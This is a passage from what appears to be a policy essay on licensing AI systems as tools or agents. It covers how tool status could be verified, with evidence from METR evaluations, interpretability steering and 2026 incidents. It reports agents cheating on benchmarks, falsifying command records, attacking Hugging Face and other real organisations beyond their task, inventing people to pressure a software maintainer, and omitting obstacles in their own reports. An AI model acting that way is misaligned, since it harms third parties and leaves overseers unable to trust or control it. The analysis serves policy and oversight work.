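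Licensing the weights would require the fewest decisions, which the regulator could make before release. But weights alone only produce text, so every model would pass as a tool. If the regulator also considered what people could easily build with the weights, nearly every capable general-purpose model would fail. In practice, the licence would then depend on how capable the model was.

Tool status makes more sense for a complete system. Feng and colleagues propose something similar, an "autonomy certificate" from an independent body. It would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate with a particular model, prompts and connected programs, in a particular environment. A developer that changed any of these would have to renew the certificate, though a minor update could get a quicker review. In one of their examples, a new tool that can alter a database might give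 the agent more occasions to ask for approval.

Licensing each deployment would fit the facts best. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel see a case for reassessing agents regularly in each deployment, because one model's scores can vary so much with its scaffold and surroundings. But this would require far more decisions than licensing models or systems. Suppose a developer has one model and twenty products based on it, each with 50,000 business customers who choose their own settings. The regulator would make one decision if it licensed the weights, twenty if it licensed the systems and a million if it licensed the deployments. Many of the million applicants would be people like the shop owner, who does not know how to write a safety case.

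The most workable choice is probably to license the system and make the developer lock the settings that affect its status as a tool. B could get a licence if its owner could not switch off the approvals, delegate them to another AI or connect a new program. She could change anything else without affecting its status. A provider that runs the model on its own computers could build these locks into the product it sells her, but it would also have to stop her from reaching the same model by another route. Anyone who downloads the weights can write a scaffold without locks, so a strict rule would have to forbid the release of capable weights or require whoever assembles the system to get a licence.

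## Whether tool status can be verified

Suppose a developer applies for a licence for configuration B and has locked the approval step so the shop owner can't switch it off. The developer has to show that the product never runs a command without a person's approval. If the law also covers systems that people could easily turn into agents, the developer has to show that modest changes wouldn't make the product act alone.

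The claim that a product waits for approval needs different evidence from the claim that people can't make it act alone. An inspector can check the first by reading the software, running it and trying to break it. The second depends on what thousands of programmers might do after the product's release, some of them with scaffolds that nobody has written yet. One successful conversion would disprove the second claim, but failed attempts can't prove it because someone might still find a way.

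### Reading the code

The easiest check is to read the scaffold without running it. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, tried this on ten programs built with AutoGen, a free framework for connecting language models to other software. Three researchers rated each program's autonomy as lower, middle or higher on five attributes: what actions it can take, where it runs, how its component agents interact, how often it consults a person, and whether anyone can see what it is doing.

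A few settings determine much of the rating. In AutoGen, one setting controls human input. "Always" makes an agent ask for input after every step, "terminate" lets it continue until it receives a command to stop, and "never" lets it continue without waiting for anyone. Another setting determines whether the agent's code runs inside a container, which prevents the code from directly altering the host computer. An inspector can find these settings with a text search.

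Few of the ten programs could have met a rule that licensed only tools. Seven got the highest autonomy rating for human input. Eight got it for actions, because they could run arbitrary code, and none was limited to conversation.

The settings can also mislead an inspector. An agent set to "always" may continue after a delay if its developer has supplied an automatic reply. GraphRAG, one of the two programs rated least autonomous for human input, consulted its user through one component, while the components that did the work ran without human involvement.

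The raters' overall agreement was 0.64 on a scale called kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0.64 means that raters agreed in 82 per cent of cases, if chance alone would produce agreement half the time. For actions, kappa was only 0.30, which means 65 per cent agreement on the same assumption. Developers had added their own tools or combined AutoGen with other frameworks, so it was hard to tell what a program could do. The pilot was small, but raters agreed least about actions, the attribute that matters most for tool status. A regulator could make programs easier to assess by requiring a complete list of connected programs with each licence application.

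For configuration B, an inspector could establish fairly convincingly that every command in the submitted version passes through the approval step. The inspector couldn't tell from the code how the model behaves in unfamiliar conditions, how the owner responds to it, what outside services allow it to do, or what other developers will build with the same framework. AutoGen runs code in a container by default, and most of the programs kept its default settings, but Cihon and colleagues found that one program, Composio, consistently overrode the container setting.

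### Trying to make it act alone

To find out whether people could turn a product into an agent, testers have to try to do it themselves. They use better prompts, scaffolds or further training to bring out the most the model can do, which is called elicitation. They also need a version of the model without its usual safeguards, because otherwise they may mistake a refusal for an inability.

Even good elicitation gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the model succeeded in all 12 attempts. The institute tested it without the public version's guardrails against cyberattacks, but still said the results didn't show the upper limit of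 the model's abilities.

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has the best-known measure of how well a model works by itself. Its 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Paid experts first do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. Its staff then choose a scaffold that suits the model, using a small set of practice tasks, and run the model six times on each task in a larger set. Finally, they fit a curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is:

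P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

P(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and k is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and k is 1, the model has an 80 per cent chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20 per cent chance of completing an eight-hour one.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a system can complete, not how long it runs unsupervised. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The time horizon also doesn't show whether a product waits for approval, because METR supplies a scaffold that lets the model act. It does help show what someone else could build with the model. If a law classed a system as an agent when a skilled programmer could get it to finish half of a set of day-long jobs, the law would set a limit of about eight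 hours on a measure like the time horizon.

### Three results for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and got three very different time horizons. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored the cheating:

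| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Under a licensing limit of 40 hours, the same test runs would classify the model as a tool if cheating counted as failure and as an agent if it didn't. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the wording could change the classification too.

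METR's standard method makes sense for measuring whether a model can do its assigned task. A regulator asking whether a model can act alone might reasonably score cheating differently, because a model that finds and extracts hidden code has taken several steps that nobody requested. It would be sensible to report both results and to decide before the test begins which one matters for the licence.

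Models from other companies have this problem too. CheatBench, a test from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, measures how often models take forbidden shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* (2026) gives rates from 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for Grok.

Measurements of very capable models are imprecise even without cheating, because testers can find a model's limit only if some tasks are too hard for it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so its estimated time horizon of 12 hours had an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and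 more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

Real work also seems to be much harder for models than tests with clear right answers. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data to estimate the length of task that agents inside AI companies complete 80 per cent of the time. The estimates are about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, with OpenAI's figure adjusted upward for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives roughly six and nine hours, which is 41 and 33 times as long. An applicant for a tool licence would therefore prefer to have its model tested on messy office work, where it looks less capable, but a cautious regulator would use clean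 tasks, because someone who turns a tool into an agent can choose jobs that suit it.

### What better scaffolds can add

A regulator would also want to know how much a new scaffold can improve an unchanged model. Figures on progress inside companies don't measure this directly. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. These figures don't separate the effect of better models from that of better scaffolds, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents.

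The possible gain from one simple scaffold, which retries a job until it succeeds, is easier to work out. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results, its success rate for one attempt is:

1/3 + (1/3 × 0.5) = 50 per cent

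With up to five attempts, the rate rises to:

1/3 + (1/3 × (1 − 0.5⁵)) ≈ 66 per cent

In an afternoon, a programmer could write a loop that lets GPT-5 attempt each task up to five times. If the scaffold can tell when an attempt has succeeded, this would take the model from the edge of a 50 per cent cut-off to well above it. Five attempts would succeed 97 per cent of the time if each had an independent 50 per cent chance on every task. But GPT-5 always fails some tasks, so a regulator who relied on that figure would greatly overestimate the gain.

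### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose testers run the locked version of configuration B 300 times, using instructions meant to make it bypass the approval step, and it never does. If the true rate of bypasses is p, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)^300. The largest rate that still gives clean results 5 per cent of the time is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the bypass rate is below about 1 per cent. If 50,000 customers each moved one database under the same conditions, up to about 500 of the moves could still include a command that nobody approved.

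Showing that a model can do something takes far fewer runs than showing that it rarely fails. Twelve successes in 12 attempts, as in the UK test, are enough to be 95 per cent confident that the success rate exceeds 78 per cent. To show with the same confidence that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 runs, testers would need about 300,000 runs without a failure. At $168 each, the median cost of a run in the UK test, these would cost about $50 million, though most tests of an approval step would be much shorter and cheaper.

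The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If testers ran each of 50 tasks six times, they would have 300 runs, but the model might behave the same way each time it got the same task. They would then have only 50 independent results, and the upper limit would rise from 1 per cent to nearly 6 per cent.

Even 300 independent runs are evidence only about the conditions tested. If all of them used one hosting company's software, they would not show what happens when a customer connects an email account containing text written by strangers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0 per cent of cases in a new evaluation, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. The improvement looks large, but OpenAI based the evaluation on the Hugging Face incident, and models might exceed their authority in other ways. The strength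 of the result also depends on the number of runs. For example, zero cases in 100 runs would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent.

Models can also recognise some tests, which is why Cohen and his co-authors don't think testing can clear long-term planning agents.

### Looking inside the model

A model's behaviour in a test may be misleading, so a regulator could try to measure its tendency to act alone from the numbers inside it, as Seán Boddy and Joshua Joseph propose in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*. They divide agency into three dimensions. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps its preferences across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds without human oversight, making reasonable assumptions instead of asking questions. Goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles, by trying other strategies.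 In the shop, a model with high goal persistence would look for another way to export the database when the usual command failed.

Boddy and Joseph would measure each dimension with a linear probe. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, h. A probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), which applies the method to traits such as willingness to take risks, writes the score as:

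score = w · h + b

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Researchers train the probe on examples with and without the trait, so that a high score indicates the trait is present.

They can also change the trait by adding a multiple of some direction v to the model's internal numbers while it is running:

h ← h + αv

As a simplified example, a layer might have two numbers, h = (2, 1), instead of the thousands in a real layer, and a probe for independence might have w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1. The score is w·h + b = 1.2 + 0.8 − 1 = 1. If v is the same as w and α is −2, adding αv changes h to (0.8, −0.6), and the score falls to −1.

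In Boddy and Joseph's version, a regulator or company sets a target between −1 and 1 for each dimension. One probe supplies the direction v, a second measures the result, and a control program adjusts α until the measurement reaches the target. Boddy and Joseph suggest that regulators could use such measurements to enforce the ceilings on agency that the paper proposes, and for mandatory tests and limits in particular industries. They expect a model's internal numbers to be harder to fake than its answers. But they report no experiment and acknowledge that the method still needs empirical validation.

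*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) provides a partial test. Yap, an independent researcher, trained probes for five traits on the open model Qwen 3.5 and used them to steer it in 50 short scenarios. The model could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user for help. Without steering, 78 per cent of its actions were requests to the user. When Yap steered it towards autonomy, the average number of requests per scenario fell from 1.04 to 0.12, and the average number of other actions rose from 0.30 to 2.10.

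This shows that researchers can change one kind of independence by intervening inside a model. The other results give less support to setting three separate agency ceilings. All five directions mainly affected whether the model acted or deferred to the user. Persistence, the trait closest to Boddy and Joseph's goal persistence, had the weakest probe, and steering it produced no significant change in behaviour.

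Yap also found that a probe can be accurate without detecting a cause of the model's behaviour. The probes for risk-taking and for eagerness to use tools were about equally accurate, but steering with the tool-use probe made the model use more tools, while steering with the risk-taking probe only suppressed its activity. A low score on a probe for independence would therefore not prove that a product will wait for its user.

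The experiment is also evidence against the claim that a model trained to ask permission will stay passive after people download it. Yap made the model much more likely to act without retraining it, and has published the code and steering directions for others to use. Finding those directions took a lot of preparatory work, however. Yap also counted actions without measuring how well the steered model completed its tasks, and it took no action in 30 per cent of scenarios.

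### Limits that an inspector can keep checking

A regulator can check some limits for as long as people use the product. Suppose configuration B runs on its developer's servers, which release a command only after the shop owner approves it on her phone. The hosting company keeps its own record of every command it receives from the assistant. An inspector could compare that record with the record of approvals, and 201 commands with only 200 approvals would reveal a breach. Approvals that arrived every half-second all night would suggest that a program was approving the commands instead of the owner. The inspector could also submit an unapproved command and check that the servers refused it.

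These checks don't require a prediction about the model, so they are better evidence that the product leaves actions to a person than a behavioural test is. But the inspector has to check each limit separately. For example, Cihon and colleagues point out that an AutoGen container protects the computer it runs on but still allows internet access by default.

These checks don't cover other ways of using the same model. If the owner used a script to copy commands from an ordinary chat window, the developer's records would show only a very busy conversation. If the owner downloaded the model, the developer would have no records of its use.

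The inspector would also need more access than many outside evaluators get now. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5, it could query the model for ten business days and used five tasks. It said the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR said OpenAI's review hadn't changed its conclusions, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

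METR later got much deeper access at Anthropic, where it worked with internal data and interviewed staff from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic then removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help other AI developers. That study was about the pace of AI development, but an inspection of tool status would raise the same conflict between publishing evidence and keeping it from competitors. A regulator could keep such evidence confidential if it had the legal power to demand the evidence and publish its own conclusions.

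Some facts would still have to come from the developer. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI completed for the evaluation of GPT-5. The answers increased METR's confidence that the results were not misleading. A licensing law could require developers to answer similar questions and penalise false answers.

### Changes after licensing

All this evidence concerns one version of a product, and developers often replace the model inside it. According to OpenAI's safety report on an update to GPT-6 Astra, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as the old one on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported its work. If the assistant in configuration B did this, the owner would approve commands with less information, even though nobody had changed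 the approval step.

A new model can also be much easier to turn into an agent. METR at first found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but Newsroom America puts the doubling time at four months. If a developer licensed a product using a model with a two-hour time horizon and kept up with the faster pace, the product's model would have an eight-hour horizon after eight months. If the rule set an eight-hour limit, an annual inspection would come four months after the product reached it.

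Customers can also change a product. A company might fine-tune its assistant (train it further) on records of work by experienced employees who rarely ask for permission. The assistant could learn to ask less often, and an inspector who compared the scaffold's code before and after would find no difference. If the approval step is on the developer's server, the assistant would still have to wait for approval, but fine-tuning might make the model easier to use as an agent elsewhere.

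A product can also lose its tool status without changing, if somebody publishes a better scaffold for the model inside it. The regulator would then need to test an old model again, which isn't always possible. When METR introduced new tasks and testing software in January 2026, its estimates for individual models changed somewhat. METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available and others would have needed significant changes to the scaffold. A licence could require the developer to keep a working copy of each approved version for the regulator.

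Publishing a model's weights is the hardest change to deal with, because people who have downloaded them can keep using them after a licence expires. A licensing authority would have to decide before the weights are published whether the model could still count as a tool after years of improvements in scaffolds and steering. It could give testers a larger budget for modifying such a model than for one that customers can reach only through the developer's servers.

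Feng and colleagues suggest a quicker check for minor updates, and one of METR's reviews shows how this might work. METR had found that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create certain serious risks. When OpenAI produced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR checked whether the model's architecture, training incentives or available actions had changed in ways that mattered for those risks. It found no such change and estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the existing trend.

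A workable renewal rule would have to identify the exact version of the system that the licence covers, and specify what happens after each kind of change:

| Change | Finding that may no longer hold | What the rule could require |
|---|---|---|
| The developer updates the model | How it behaves, and how easily people could make it an agent | Short review of a minor update, full tests of a major one |
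| The developer connects a new program | Every command passes through the approval step | New code inspection before the change takes effect |
| A customer fine-tunes the model | How it behaves | A standard set of tests on the tuned version before use |
| Somebody publishes a better scaffold | Modest changes won't make it an agent | Periodic retesting, even if the product hasn't changed |
| The developer publishes the weights | Any limit that the developer's servers enforce | Separate approval before publication |

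The rule would also have to say what happens when a test is inconclusive. If the cut-off is 40 hours, a result of anywhere between 13 and 11,400 hours doesn't settle whether people could easily turn the product into an agent. If the developer has to prove that they couldn't, few of the most capable models will stay licensed, even in products that always wait for approval. If the regulator has to prove that they could, some models will stay licensed because they are too capable for the available tests to measure.

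## Whether the line separates dangerous systems from safer ones

A reliable test for tool status would be useful only if the systems that failed it did more harm than those that passed. In 2026, agents from two companies broke into the computer systems of organisations unrelated to their work. A chat assistant could not have done this by itself. But people can also be harmed by following advice, and two large experiments give some idea of what systems that only answer questions can do.

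### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. Each agent could run commands on a computer and install software packages from an internal store. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or each other. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public models from carrying out cyberattacks.

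Each agent had instructions to exploit one particular weakness in a program. In some tasks this was impossible. OpenAI reports that none of its models has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents later discussed with each other. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one of them began leaving messages for others in the package store they all shared.

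METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents then joined this improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of finishing their task, because the results would help the others.

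Agents also got onto the internet on 8 July. Two days later, one found 14 publicly exposed Hugging Face user credentials and shared them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face. They ran commands on 41 worker programs in its live data service, took passwords and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker program to having administrator access to several groups of computers. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

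Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI and METR disagree in their reports about why they did. OpenAI says the agents were searching for solutions to the tasks. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to find out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they got them. METR also found that agents recognised the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway.

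METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts. To analyse them, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they warn that it probably made errors they didn't catch. The agents had falsified commands or results in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though METR found only small tests of this technique. A regulator that uses command records to prove that a product waits for approval would have to keep those records where the model can't alter them.

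### Incidents at Anthropic and AISI

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for cases in which Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude entered a real organisation's systems without permission, and that three organisations were affected. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, so it didn't have to break out of the test environment.

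The three models involved reacted differently to signs that a target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company instead, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised each time that the system was real but continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that computer to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, it reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but it then concluded that it was still in a simulation. The third model, which Anthropic had built for internal research, broke into one company's application and stopped by itself when it found that the company had no connection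 with the test.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. That fairly describes how Claude got online, but it fits Opus 4.7's behaviour less well, because that model carried on after recognising that the system was real.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in late July, in a test that deliberately gave agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. This suggests that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35.

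In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, then invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, though it thinks some of the attempts came close to succeeding. Mistakes in the instructions had made the challenge look impossible in some runs, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

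### What a ban on agents would have prevented

In all these cases, software ran the model's commands without waiting for a person, so a rule that stopped everyone from running agents would have prevented the break-ins. This is the best evidence so far for regulating systems by whether they act.

The same rule would have stopped many thousands of harmless runs. About one in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic reviewed led to a break-in, while about one in 12 of AISI's runs included an unsanctioned action. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because AISI also counted failed attempts, but the risk from an agent still seems to depend a lot on its task, access and safeguards. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they could reason for longer, which gives some support to Osogami's proposal to limit how long an agent works alone.

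Safeguards might prevent most such attacks without a ban. OpenAI repeated the benchmark with the software and instructions from Codex, its coding product. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside their task could fall to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. A second model that reviews risky commands would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs OpenAI checked. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe, so an outside group should repeat these experiments.

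Human review had mixed results. In AISI's case, the software maintainer stopped the malicious code. At OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package store as a message board, but the people on call advised that the test could continue.

### Persuasion by text

Harm from advice is harder to find in incident records than harm from actions. A computer break-in leaves logs and a victim who can complain, but someone who changes her mind after a chat and then makes a bad decision may never connect the two. Counting known incidents would therefore make tools look safer than they are, so experiments are a better guide.

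*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a person, and then rated their agreement again. Elite debaters, who had researched the issues and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000, moved ratings 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The AI models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

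The AI models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they give. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the AI had to write short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

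In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Chatting with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for chatting with a professional fundraiser.

When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they detected no remaining effect on giving. The participants were paid volunteers, and people who hadn't agreed to a long chat with a stranger might be harder to persuade. The study measured influence rather than harm, but it did find that a system can change what people do with their money just by sending them text.

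Whether a tools-only rule would allow such a system depends on who counts as its user. A voter who asks a chatbot about a policy is using a tool. If a campaign has the same model chat with 100,000 voters without anyone reading the messages first, the model is acting on people outside the campaign, and a regulator could reasonably call it an agent. The rule might then require an employee to send every message. This would slow the campaign down, but an employee can paste 300 words in a few seconds. The experiment limited speed and length together, so it doesn't show how much the delay alone would matter.

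### Novices in a laboratory

A tool could also do harm by teaching somebody to make a weapon, as Aguirre warns. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps people with little or no laboratory experience carry out the steps in making a virus. They randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the models' safety filters. The participants worked on five tasks in a laboratory for eight weeks, without a teacher.

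The main measure was completion of the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed them, which is not a significant difference. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

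For those models, the trial weakens the objection that a tool could turn a beginner into a weapons maker. But so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

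The result is also a poor guide to later models, or to trained biologists, who are better at recognising a wrong answer. Models in the trial often suggested incorrect genetic sequences and materials, which a novice would struggle to notice. Hong and colleagues caution against using their findings to estimate the worst case.

### Tools joined into an agent

A customer could also build an agent out of licensed tools. Suppose the shop owner buys two AI assistants. One proposes the next command for moving her database, and the other answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether a command looks safe. Neither can run commands. She writes a short script, with no AI in it, that runs every command that gets a "yes" and sends the result back to the first assistant. The script and the two assistants together work much like configuration C, although both assistants still do only what their licences allow.

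There appears to be no public record of harm from licensed tools joined in this way, since no government licenses tools. The closest evidence is the attack on Hugging Face, although the systems joined there were already agents. METR found that the group of agents reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. In AISI's test, later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left behind. A regulator who tested one agent at a time would have missed both effects. The same could happen with tools because, as Drexler accepts, a set of services may begin to behave like an agent.

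The law could require a licence for the combination, but the shop owner may not realise that her script has turned two tools into an agent.

### Models that nobody has released

A rule that required a licence only when a developer released a model would not have covered most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. METR estimates that about 95 per cent of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and only a small number of its staff used it.

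The behaviour began in training. On 8 May, an agent in a training run got a spreadsheet task that needed files it couldn't reach, and it tried to get online through the package store. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded, and an OpenAI team noticed. Agents gained administrator rights over the store on 26 June. OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July after it crashed, but restarted its cybersecurity tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such warnings and failed to act on them.

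OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using systems they weren't supposed to, and that this behaviour became more common during one training run. This complicates a tools-only rule, because a finished product might qualify as a tool even though agents ran throughout its development.

The law could also cover training and internal use, but a strict version would hinder the regulator's own tests of whether a product can be made to act alone. Such tests are also risky, since models that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were testing as agents entered or attacked real systems. A tools-only law would therefore need to allow testing under certain conditions. AISI now intends to justify internet access for each test and to monitor tests while they run, and a testing licence could require both.

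### Controllable rather than safe

People who favour tools can accept much of this evidence, because their position doesn't require tools to be harmless. Aguirre's aim is to keep AI under human control. If a campaign uses a chatbot to mislead voters, somebody chose to do that, and a court can order that person to stop. By contrast, nobody at OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI discovered its part in the attack only a week after the attack ended.

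This reply is convincing when the authorities can find the person responsible and the damage is limited. It is much weaker for a biological weapon, since punishing whoever asked the questions would come too late. It also assumes that the person is really in control. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI with the wrong objectives could persuade the people who audit it. Those people would still formally make every decision, so the AI could keep its tool status.

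Regulators could cover unreleased models by licensing training as well, as Aguirre's tiers do for systems strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. OpenAI's research model would probably have needed approval under that rule. But an official who approved the plan before training began could not have known how the agents would behave, so the licence would also have had to require OpenAI to report unauthorised internet access and pause the work. OpenAI would then have had to stop on 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, even if it had planned to sell the finished model only as a chat assistant.

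## How existing rules draw similar lines

Rules on medicine, lending and hiring already regulate software that assists a decision more lightly than software that makes one. Their drafters had particular uses in mind, not general-purpose models. But like a licensing authority, they had to define what a person must do before a decision counts as that person's own.

### Medical software that a clinician can check

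The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that helps to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device, so the developer often needs the agency's permission to sell it. In December 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians. The current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains the four conditions that exempt software must meet:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and sensors.
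2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition comes closest to defining a tool. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what data the software needs, how they built and tested it, and how its logic applies to the patient. If the software lists treatments for kidney failure, for example, the doctor should be able to see which guideline it used, how her patient matches the criteria, and whether any expected data was missing.

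The doctor also needs enough time to check the software's reasoning. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because a doctor who has to act immediately is unlikely to do so. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. A doctor may follow bad advice, or fail to act because the software didn't prompt her.

The agency gives pairs of examples in which a small change turns unregulated software into a regulated device:

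| Software the FDA leaves alone | Change that makes it a regulated device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts them for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and earlier treatment | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Recommends either ordinary care or a surgeon for chronic back pain | Does the same for acute pain after an injury |
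| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate treatment |

All eight programs only advise a clinician, who decides what to do. A tools-only licence would treat them alike, but the FDA also considers the kind of data and whether the clinician has time to think.

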